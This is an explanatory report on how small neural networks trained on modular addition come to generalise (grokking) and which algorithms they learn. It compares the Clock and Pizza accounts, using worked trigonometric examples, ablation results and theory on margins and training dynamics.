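# The algorithms neural networks learn for modular arithmetic, and what their behaviour reveals about them

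## Modular addition, delayed generalisation and the algorithm people expect

Modular addition is addition in which the numbers wrap round at a fixed value, the modulus p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 11 o'clock is 4 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In general, the answer to a + b is the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by p, so it always lies between 0 and p − 1.

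Modular addition takes one line of code, but since 2022 researchers have been training small neural networks to do it from examples alone, then examining the trained networks to find out how they reach their answers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit the examples. The networks use functions that repeat at regular intervals to score every possible answer, then choose the one with the highest score, rather than adding the numbers and taking a remainder. Researchers still disagree about whether different networks use different algorithms or versions of the same one.

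### The task and its data

For a modulus p there are p² pairs (a, b), each with one correct answer, so the task fits into a table of p rows and p columns. With p = 6, the row for 4 is 4, 5, 0, 1, 2, 3. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used p = 59, which makes 3,481 pairs. Other common choices are 97 (9,409 pairs) and 113 (12,769 pairs). The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the pairs and holds back the rest as a test set. Accuracy on the test set shows whether the network has learned the rule or only memorised the training examples.

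Liu (2023), in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, trained a small network on a table with randomly chosen entries. The network memorised the training pairs but did not generalise to the others, because the table had no pattern. A perfect score on the training set is therefore very weak evidence about what a network has learned.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tables for about a dozen operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network fitted the training pairs almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). Its accuracy on the test pairs barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking", after a word for deep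 understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel.

Generalisation is also delayed for addition, though usually by less. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a two-layer network on 20% of the addition table for p = 97. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs at step 1,000 and passed 99% on the test pairs at step 33,000.

Weight decay and the share of the table used for training seem to matter most. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so large weights last only if they keep the error down. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, suggest that memorising gets more complex with every extra training pair, whereas a general rule stays equally complex however many pairs there are. Past some amount of data the rule is the simpler solution, and weight decay pushes the network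 towards it. Their results with p = 113 fit this explanation. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, those trained on 30 to 50% generalised late, and those trained on 10 or 20% did not generalise within 40,000 passes through the data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, give a related explanation based on the overall size of the weights. As that size grows, the training loss falls and stays low, while the test loss falls and then rises again, so a network with large weights can fit its training data and still perform poorly on the test data.

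It is less clear how essential weight decay is. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without some form of regularisation (weight decay or another pressure towards simpler solutions), but Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for their division run, to show how late generalisation can begin. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove for a much simpler toy problem that grokking can happen without weight decay, and that too much weight decay can stop the network from generalising. Weight decay still looks like the main control on grokking in modular addition. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to weight decay and to the learning rate (the size of each step), and finds that measured delays in modular addition follow this scaling. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026)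 reports runs on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 combinations of weight decay and learning rate, and sorts them into four outcomes: grokking, memorising without generalising, fitting the training data and then losing it again, and never fitting it at all.

Nor does grokking arrive every time. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer of about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10 with many random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). With weight decay at 0.1, 86 of 100 seeds generalised; at 0.01, only 81 of 300 did. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects nothing but the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers, reversed the outcome for 49 of those 300 seeds and left the total nearly the same. I would not lean too hard on the exact rates. -

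Ootani's paper is a single-author preprint that counts a run as grokked once test accuracy reaches 70%, and the gap between fitting and generalising was short in its runs. But its larger point agrees with Manir and Rupa's results at p = 97. None of their five four-layer networks grokked with one set of training settings, but all five did with a wider network, lighter weight decay and a higher learning rate. An analysis of one trained network therefore covers only one of the outcomes that training could have produced.

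### What is inside the network

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo p = 113 has all the components that matter later in this report. It receives each input number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the position for that number. This format carries no information about order or size, so 3 is as far from 4 as it is from 90.

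The network then replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers. Training can move these embeddings anywhere, so any arrangement they end up in is learned. To see the arrangement in fewer dimensions, researchers plot the embeddings along their principal components, the directions in which they spread out most. Zhong and colleagues usually found that the embeddings lay on a circle in the plane of the first two components.

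Attention then combines the embeddings of a and b into one vector, using a weighted sum whose weights also depend on a and b. In this network the weight on a is close to σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is a learned score for each number and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any value to between 0 and 1. The weight on b is one minus the weight on a. Because the weights depend on the inputs and multiply the embeddings, attention can produce products of the two embeddings. In some experiments the weights are held constant, so attention can only add the embeddings.

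The blended vector goes to a hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its preactivation, and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0. With constant attention, the network needs ReLU to get the whole table right. Without it, every score would be the sum of one term that depends on a and one that depends on b. Summed over all pairs, the correct answers would then have the same total score as the answers that are too high by one, so the correct answer could not score highest for every pair.

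Finally, the network computes a logit, or score, for each candidate answer c from 0 to 112 and picks the candidate with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. Two networks can give the same answer to every problem and still have quite different margins.

Researchers find out which parts of a network matter by ablation, which means removing a part or replacing it with something simpler and seeing how the output changes. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) rose from about 0.0000002 to 24.3, far worse than the 4.7 that blind guessing gives. Accuracy did not change when they cut a path that lets information bypass the hidden layer.

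### Frequencies and cosets

The periodic functions in these networks are mostly cosines and sines. A cosine of frequency k goes round k times while its input runs once through the p numbers, so each step of 1 turns it by an angle w = 2πk/p. On a clock with p = 12, and with 12 o'clock as 0, three frequencies give these values of cos(wx):

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
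| k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| k = 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 |

At k = 1, the cosine is the same for 1 o'clock and 11 o'clock. The cosine and sine together give each hour a position on a circle. At k = 1 the twelve hours are in their usual order around the circle. At k = 5 they still have twelve separate positions, but in a shuffled order. At k = 3 there are only four positions, and 0, 4 and 8 share one of them.

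The set {0, 4, 8} is a coset because its members all leave the same remainder when divided by 4, a factor of 12. The other cosets of this kind are {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Frequency 3 identifies only which of these four sets an hour belongs to. Frequency 4 groups the hours by their remainder when divided by 3, and the two remainders together determine the hour.

Most experiments use a prime modulus, which has no factors to make cosets of this kind, so every frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives each number its own place on the circle. Some of those places are very close together. With p = 113 and k = 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a full turn, which puts 8 almost on top of 0. The cosine is 0.998 for 8 and 0.994 for 16. Numbers this close together form an approximate coset. A network that scored candidates with this frequency alone would give the right answer and one that is off by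 8 nearly the same logit. Frequency 35 separates these two answers because it puts 8 almost opposite 0, where the cosine is −0.990. Trained networks generally combine several frequencies, which widens the margin between the right answer and the others.

### Two meanings of "intended algorithm"

Most people would compute a + b modulo p by adding the two integers and then taking the remainder. This is the intended algorithm in the everyday sense, but nobody builds it into the network. The loss depends only on the scores for the final answer, and the data does not include the ordinary sum, which can be as large as 2p − 2.

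Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p gives the same table as adding modulo p − 1, once the symbols are renamed. A network that receives only arbitrary symbols therefore cannot tell the two tasks apart. Its training does not require it to add and take the remainder, so it makes little sense to call it a failure of training when the network does something else.

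The phrase "intended algorithm" has since also come to mean a method based on rotation. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their networks turn each number into an angle, add the angles with trigonometric identities, and favour the candidate answer that matches the total. Later authors call this method the Clock, and many came to expect networks to learn it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on multiplication, takes it as settled that the method for addition "has been fully reverse-engineered". The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a network that follows the rotation method faithfully is not adding integers and taking remainders. Networks can also depart from the rotation method, as those running the so-called Pizza algorithm do. It is clearer to use "intended algorithm" only for adding and taking the remainder, and to call the other one the rotation method.

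What the networks learn can be called a heuristic in some sense, although heuristics usually fail now and then and a fully trained network can be right on every pair. It resembles a heuristic because it selects the answer by comparing scores. At p = 59, the network scores all 59 candidates for every pair, producing 205,379 logits over the whole table, and the answer is the candidate with the highest logit. The correct answer leads by more on some pairs than on others, whereas adding and taking the remainder involves no scores that could vary. In one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied, the correct logit depended strongly on the difference a − b, so 10 + 10 and 1 + 19 could get quite different scores for the same correct answer of 20.

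### Functions, algorithms and implementations

Two procedures are functionally equivalent if they give the same answer on all p² pairs. For modular addition, one can check every pair, which is rare in the study of neural networks. Manir and Rupa's network that passed 99% accuracy at step 33,000 levelled off at about 99.35% on 7,527 test pairs. It therefore got about 49 of them wrong, so it is not functionally equivalent to addition modulo 97.

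A stored table of 3,481 answers, a program that adds and takes the remainder, and a network that compares angles can all agree on every pair while using different methods. In his work on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such systems. The function is which output goes with which input. The algorithm is how the system represents its inputs and the steps it takes with them. The implementation is whatever carries out those steps, which in a network means particular weights and neurons.

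Much of the disagreement depends on where to draw the line between an algorithm and its implementation, which is less clear than the line between a function and an algorithm. The main network of Nanda and colleagues relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and another, trained from a different seed, relied on 2, 9, 19 and 31. Hardly anyone would say that these two networks use different algorithms. It is harder to say whether two networks use the same algorithm when one multiplies the components of its embeddings and the other averages the embeddings and takes something like an absolute value.

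Nanda and colleagues argue that networks which generalise on this task learn variations of one algorithm, the rotation method. Zhong and colleagues respond that small changes in a network's design or starting weights can make it learn a qualitatively different algorithm, or several in parallel. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the variants all follow one abstract template, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset and only the right answer lies in all of these cosets. A fourth view is that more than one algorithm can fit the evidence for the same network and meet the usual criteria for a good explanation.

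## The case that networks rediscover one algorithm

Nanda and colleagues opened the debate by claiming that all the networks they examined use versions of the rotation method, or Clock. They called it Fourier multiplication.

The view is strongest when combined with later theory. The addition table has a symmetry that makes waves natural building blocks for it, and training seems to produce weights made of waves rather than other weights that would fit the table just as well. If so, any network that generalises should learn much the same trigonometric algorithm, with chance determining little more than which frequencies it uses.

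### Adding numbers by adding angles

When p = 59, a = 20 and b = 50, the ordinary sum is 70, so the right answer is 70 − 59 = 11. The Clock reaches 11 without computing 70.

Each number x can be given the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p and k is a chosen frequency. With p = 59 and k = 17, adding 1 to x adds 17/59 of a full turn. The number 20 is therefore at 340/59 turns, which is 45/59 after dropping whole turns, and 50 is at 24/59 by the same calculation. These angles add up to 69/59 of a turn, which is the same position as 10/59. The number 11, which is 20 + 50 mod 59, is also at 10/59, because 11 × 17 = 187 = 3 × 59 + 10. Adding angles reduces the sum mod p automatically, because adding p to a number adds exactly k whole turns and leaves its position on the circle unchanged.

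A network does not store angles, but it can store coordinates. Its embedding can hold cos(wx) and sin(wx) for each number x, which here gives (0.080, −0.997) for 20 and (−0.833, 0.553) for 50. To find the coordinates of the summed angle, the network needs the two angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

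Filling in the numbers gives −0.066 + 0.551 = 0.485 for the first line and 0.831 + 0.044 = 0.875 for the second. These are the coordinates of the point at 10/59 of a turn. This is the difficult step for a network, because it requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other. According to Nanda and colleagues, attention and the hidden layer carry it out.

The last step compares the result with every candidate c, using a third identity:

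cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as output weights, and the whole step is a weighted sum. Candidate 11 scores 1, the highest value a cosine can take, and no other candidate reaches it because 59 is prime. Candidate 12 is off by one and scores −0.24, while candidate 18 is off by seven and scores 0.994.

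### Why one frequency is not enough

Candidates 18 and 4 are a problem because both score 0.994, less than 0.006 below the right answer. Choosing another frequency does not help, because with a prime modulus every frequency produces the same 59 scores, just assigned to different candidates.

Adding the scores from several frequencies helps, as it did with frequencies 14 and 35 at p = 113. The table lists the right answer and the wrong answers that score closest to it for frequencies 17, 3 and 44.

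| Candidate c | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 31 and 50 | 0.080 | 0.994 | 0.862 | 1.936 |
| 7 and 15 | 0.575 | 0.289 | 0.994 | 1.858 |
| 4 and 18 | 0.994 | −0.618 | 0.185 | 0.562 |

The former runners-up, 4 and 18, now score far lower. The new runners-up, 31 and 50, total 1.936 against 3 for the right answer, so the margin has grown from under 0.006 to 1.064. All the cosines peak together at the right answer, and at least one of them lowers the total everywhere else. Physicists call this constructive interference, as do Nanda and colleagues.

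A tiny margin would still give the right answer every time, but training favours the larger margin that several frequencies provide. The loss converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, and it is lower when the right answer has a high probability. To give 11 a probability of 99% with frequency 17 alone, a network would have to multiply its scores by about 930. With the three frequencies together, a factor of 6 is enough. Large factors need large weights, which weight decay shrinks. The work on a shared abstract algorithm addresses how few frequencies a network can manage with.

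### Evidence from a trained transformer

If a network uses the Clock, each of its stages should have specific properties. Nanda and colleagues checked each stage of their main network, which they had trained on 30% of the table for p = 113.

The analysis began with the embeddings. With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, since frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine. An arbitrary set of embeddings would contain some of all 56. The trained embeddings contained noticeable amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

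The attention step came next, with four heads working in parallel. In each head, the weight on a was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, a formula that explained about 98 to 99% of the variance. (A formula that explains 100% of the variance reproduces the numbers exactly, and one that explains 0% does no better than their average.) Two of the heads multiplied this wave by embedding components of the same frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other, which gave the products that the angle-sum identities need. The other two heads had opposite patterns that cancelled out, and they only amplified the embeddings. The hidden layer therefore seems to do most of the multiplying for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

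For 433 of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, a simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The formula combined sines and cosines of a and b with products of two of them. These neurons fell into groups by frequency, and each group's output weights consisted almost entirely of waves at that frequency.

The clearest result concerns the weights from the hidden neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce this 113-by-512 matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues then measured the hidden layer's output along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 41, they found 44.8·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 44.8·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which is 44.8 times the angle-sum expansion of cos(w(a + b)). The match was rougher elsewhere, with coefficients of 64.6 and 68.5 at frequency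 42. Across the ten directions, the identity explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

Finally, they fitted the logits. The whole table has 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.44 million. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with one adjustable coefficient, explained 95% of their variance.

### What happens when parts are removed

Each of these results is a fit, which only describes a network, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. They replaced parts of the network with the formulas or removed everything the formulas didn't cover.

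| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 hidden neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the hidden layer | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
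| Remove the ten output directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Substituting the neuron formulas raised the loss by 3%. Every other change that kept the proposed mechanism and removed the rest improved the network. Removing the mechanism raised the loss above 4.7, the level expected from random guessing. Deleting any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, but deleting any one of the other 51 frequencies did no harm.

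Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, behaved the same way, each relying on three or four key frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised each network's loss to between 6.5 and 11, while keeping only those frequencies lowered it to around 6 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a quarter to a third of the original. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other network depths, prime moduli and fractions of training data.

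### The three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues applied the same ablations to snapshots taken during training and tracked two losses that show when the rotation method forms. Restricted loss, the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, falls once those frequencies can solve the task. Excluded loss, the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, rises once the network depends on them.

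During the first 1,400 passes through the data, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. The network was fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it would later rely on, as it would if it were memorising them. From then until about pass 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was increasingly using the rotation method on the training pairs, with no visible change in test accuracy. In the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, the total size of the weights dropped sharply, the memorised part faded, and test loss finally fell steeply.

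The sudden generalisation therefore had a gradual cause. The network had learned the general method well before it generalised, but what it had memorised was still distorting its answers on new pairs. Removing everything except the five key frequencies from the half-trained network made it more accurate. In all five runs, memorisation was over by about pass 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied.

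Both quantities, as defined here, use the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can trace grokking only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Why training might favour waves

The evidence so far comes from analysing the internals of trained networks. It doesn't explain why training produces waves when a network could fit the table in other ways.

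Periodic weights can solve modular addition without any attention. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Andrey Gromov, 2023) gives explicit formulas for the weights of networks with one hidden layer that add modulo p, so such a network can be built without training. Its hidden neurons use squaring instead of ReLU, and squaring a sum produces products of its terms.

In such a construction, one neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + θ), where φ and θ are fixed shifts called phases. It squares this value and passes it to candidate c with the weight cos(wc + φ + θ). The square contains the product 2·cos(wa + φ)·cos(wb + θ), which expands to include the term cos(w(a+b) + φ + θ). Multiplying that term by the output weight gives ½·cos(w(a+b−c)), in which the phases have cancelled, plus a remainder. Every other term in the expansion still contains φ or θ, so if a network has several neurons with well-chosen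 phases, the unwanted terms add up to zero and leave exactly the Clock's score.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, used a special case of Gromov's construction to prove a stronger result. It concerns the networks that have the largest margin on their worst pair, among all networks of this type with a fixed total weight size. They proved that in every one of these largest-margin networks, each active neuron uses the same single frequency in its weights for a, b and c, and its phases are related as in the construction above. Together, the neurons cover every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

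Each neuron uses a single frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce its average contribution to the margin. Averaged over the table, that contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the amplitudes of the neuron's a-weights, b-weights and c-weights at that frequency. The limit on weight size applies to the squares of the amplitudes. If a neuron divides its allowance equally between two frequencies, each amplitude is multiplied by 0.71 and each product of three by 0.35. The two products together then come to only 71% of what one frequency would have given.

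An earlier theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues connects the margin to training. If the loss includes a penalty on weight size, then as that penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin of the network with the lowest loss approaches the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues also construct weights that fit every pair without being periodic in this way, but these have a smaller margin, so periodic weights are preferable under these conditions.

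The conditions are narrow. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, squaring neurons, no constant offsets and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 232 for p = 59. It assumes the whole table as training data and an unusual measure of weight size, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' individual sizes. It also describes the best possible network and does not prove that training finds it. In experiments, networks that met the conditions came very close to the predicted margin, and nearly all of each neuron's power lay at one frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay at p = 71, the share was typically about 90%, so the prediction held approximately outside the range of the proof. (Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for some other groups, that is, other operations with the same kind of algebraic structure.)

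The theorem requires all 56 frequencies at p = 113, but the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only three to five. Margin maximisation helps to explain why the weights are periodic, but not why the transformers use so few frequencies.

### How the waves emerge during training

Two papers from 2026 study the training process. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on the whole addition table for p = 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all eleven frequencies. The phase of each neuron's output wave was twice the phase of its input wave, which is the relation in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues when the weights for a and b are the same.

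They also tested how much the network depends on ReLU by replacing it with other functions after training, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring or the fourth power, but fell to 4.1% with a linear function and 3.6% with the cube, about what guessing among 23 candidates would give. ReLU equals half of x plus half of the absolute value of x, and in this network the x half cancels out across neurons. That leaves the absolute value, which is symmetric about zero, as squaring is. The theory's squaring neurons are therefore a more reasonable stand-in for real ones than they might appear.

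To explain where the single frequencies come from, He and colleagues analysed the early part of training, when all weights are still small. A neuron starts with random weights, which contain every frequency in small amounts. Write A for the size of its input wave at some frequency, B for the size of its output wave, and D for the mismatch between twice the input phase and the output phase. The sizes then grow at these approximate rates:

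rate of A ≈ 2p·A·B·cos(D)

rate of B ≈ p·A²·cos(D)

Growth is fastest when the phases match (D = 0), and training also pushes D towards 0. Because the growth rates contain products of A and B, a frequency that starts larger grows faster and faster while the others in the same neuron are still small. The frequency that comes to dominate is the one that happened to start large and well aligned, which He and colleagues compare to holding a winning lottery ticket. This plausibly explains why networks trained from different seeds settle on different frequencies. The formal proofs assume squaring neurons, the full table and very small starting weights, with simplified starting conditions. They also show that reducing the loss in this early stage amounts to increasing the average margin. This links their account to margin maximisation, although the margin-maximisation theorem concerned the margin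 on the worst pair.

When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the table and added strong weight decay, the network grokked, again in three stages. It first fitted training pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was also in the training set, and its accuracy on the other training pairs dropped to zero before it learned those too. It then generalised in two stages. Nanda and colleagues saw a similar order of events, but in their transformer the total weight size was already falling while the rotation method formed. In He and colleagues' network, it was still growing when test loss began its steep fall.

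He and colleagues start their analysis from waves, so one could object that they find waves because they look for them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the data. For a fixed a, the correct answer is b shifted by a, so the addition table is a collection of shifts. Shifting by 3 and then by 5 is the same as shifting by 5 and then by 3, and operations that can be reordered in this way share a set of patterns that each operation only multiplies by a constant. For shifts around a circle, these patterns are the waves of frequency 0 to p − 1. When the weights are small, the main terms driving training depend on the data only through these shifts, so each frequency evolves independently.

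On this account, weight decay acts as a threshold, because a wave survives only if it grows faster than the decay shrinks it. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the table, with random labels on a tenth of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network learned every label, including the wrong ones, and scored 0% on the test pairs. With weight decay of 0.0001, it was almost perfect on the correctly labelled training pairs, the mislabelled ones and the test pairs. At 0.0005 it still generalised but no longer reproduced the wrong labels, and at 0.001 training failed. The neurons that grew had a dominant frequency, and their growth came mainly from the correctly labelled pairs.

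Together these results make a good case that gradient training on this table leads to single-frequency neurons, but they give weaker support for the Clock as a complete method. The formula He and colleagues give for one neuron's contribution has an extra factor, cos²(w(a−b)/2), that the Clock lacks. The factor appears because their network uses the same weights for a and b, so the two phases in the construction above are equal and some of the unwanted terms no longer cancel.

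For the example of 20 and 50, an idealised version of their network with p = 59 gives the correct answer, 11, a score of 28.5, up to a constant factor. Two wrong answers, 40 (twice 20) and 41 (twice 50, less 59), get 13.75 each, and the remaining 56 get −1. The network is right, but its margin is smaller than it would be if a and b were equal, since both false peaks would then coincide with the correct answer. In the pure Clock, the margin is the same for every pair.

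### A similar pattern in image generators

The networks discussed so far pick an answer from a list. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion model, which has to draw the answer. It produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. For p = 23, they let the letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, so a model shown C and D (2 and 3) should draw an F (5). They trained on 90% of the pairs and kept (a, b) and (b, a) together in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not pass the test by swapping the letters of a pair it had trained on.

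The model grokked when each letter had one fixed picture. Its attention layer contained waves in a and in b at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. By the input to the next layer, products of one wave in a and one in b had largely replaced these single waves. Kim and colleagues then looked for the angle-sum identities, as Nanda and colleagues had done. At frequency 1, the cosine term was 138,910·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 139,849·sin(wa)·sin(wb), which very nearly matches the identity up to a constant factor. The fits explained 93 to 96% of the variance at frequencies 1, 3 and 9, and 87 to 88% at frequency 7.

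Kim and colleagues made the task harder by using 256 handwritten versions of each letter. The original design no longer grokked, even when they made it wider. The model reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs when they added a layer before attention, which sorted the varied handwriting into letters. The model did the arithmetic early in the drawing process. When they replaced the answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter, the model could correct it during the early steps, but from about step 20 of 50 it only removed the noise from the wrong letter. The periodic structure broke down at around the same point.

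The finding is valuable mainly because it extends the case to a quite different kind of output. It is less direct evidence for the Clock than the transformer results are. A diffusion model has no output weights for individual candidates, so Kim and colleagues had to estimate which directions to measure along, using the model's activity with the correct picture already in place. Because that picture shows the answer, the directions are likely to pick up functions of a + b. The single-picture version is also close to the original task, since each picture acts as a fixed symbol.

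### Does a good fit rule out other algorithms?

A formula can fit a network well even if the network implements a somewhat different one. The Pizza algorithm, the best-known alternative to the Clock, multiplies the Clock's score by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. This factor averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so the Clock formula, fitted to the logits of a network that implemented Pizza perfectly, would still explain 8/π² of the variance, or about 81%.

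The 95% that Nanda and colleagues report is well above the Pizza's 81%, so their main network does not follow the pure Pizza formula. But the Clock formula would still explain 95% even if the size of the correct logit rose and fell by nearly a third as a − b changed, in step with a wave of the same frequency. The 87% at frequency 7 in the diffusion model is only a little above the Pizza's level.

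The case rests on experiments as well as fits. Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the network's computation that the formula doesn't describe, and the network performed better. If those parts had been producing the answers, it should have performed worse. When they removed the key frequencies instead, it did worse than guessing. These results are strong evidence against a hidden lookup table, and against the waves being a by-product of some other method. They establish that these transformers find their answers with functions of a + b at a handful of frequencies.

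The reply is less effective against a rival algorithm made of the same waves. The ablation that looks most favourable to the Clock kept only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the hidden layer, and the loss fell by 77%. It discarded, among other things, everything that varies with a − b. Over the whole table, discarding that variation is the same as averaging the logits of all pairs that share an answer. The usual loss is convex, so the loss of averaged logits is never higher than the average of the separate losses. This part of the ablation therefore could not have raised the loss over the full table in any network, including one that runs the Pizza algorithm. The improvement shows that the network can do without the terms in a − b, but not that those terms were absent or that the network obtained cos(w(a+b)) by multiplying embeddings, as the Clock requires. Telling the two algorithms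 apart requires measuring how the intact network responds to a − b.

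## The case that networks learn several algorithms

The transformers that Nanda and colleagues analysed could all multiply, because their attention weights depended on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues asked whether networks still rediscover the Clock when multiplication is harder. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention. Model A has constant attention, so its attention layer can only add the two embeddings. Both networks learned the task and arranged their embeddings in circles, but only Model B behaved roughly as the Clock predicts. Zhong and colleagues worked out a different method for Model A and called it the Pizza.

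*The Clock and the Pizza* argues more broadly that the Clock is one of several solutions, and that fairly small design choices determine which one a network learns.

### Adding numbers by averaging points

For 20 + 50, again with p = 59 and frequency 17, the two numbers lie on the circle at (0.080, −0.997) and (−0.833, 0.553). The Clock multiplies these coordinates to move around the circle, while the Pizza averages them, which gives the midpoint (−0.377, −0.222) inside the circle.

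Two more identities from school trigonometry show what the midpoint contains:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2)·sin(w(a+b)/2)

Both lines contain the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). Without it, they give a point on the circle at angle w(a+b)/2, half the angle that the Clock computes. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The factor determines the midpoint's distance from the centre and which side of the centre it lies on. For 20 and 50, the line runs at 30.5° and the factor is −0.437, so the midpoint lies on the opposite side, at 210.5°, and 0.437 from the centre.

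Every pair whose answer is 11 has its midpoint on this line. Each of the other 58 answers has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into thin slices, hence the name. To add two numbers, the network has to find the line on which their midpoint lies.

A line has two directions, here 30.5° and 210.5°, and the network must treat them alike. Doubling the angle does this, because 61° and 421° are the same position. That position is 10/59 of a turn, where the number 11 sits at frequency 17. An exact doubling would need squares, since cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t. The Pizza uses an approximation instead:

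|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree at 0°, 45° and 90° and differ by at most 0.17 in between. For a midpoint (x, y), the approximate cosine is |x| − |y|, which is 0.155 in the example. The approximate sine is (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2, or 0.314. These values give an angle of about 64°, compared with the exact angle of 61°. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are 6.1° apart, so 11 is still the closest.

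The last step, the comparison with each candidate c, is the same as in the Clock and gives a score of approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a − b. The number is the same for all 59 candidates, so it never changes which one scores highest, only how far it leads the others.

### Absolute values in place of products

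In Model A, the hidden layer receives a sum of the two embeddings, so no neuron receives the product cos(wa)cos(wb). Absolute values are much easier to compute. Two neurons with opposite weights produce one exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the recipe above needs four absolute values per frequency. Trained networks use more neurons than this. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues counted 44 hidden units that together double the angle for a single circle.

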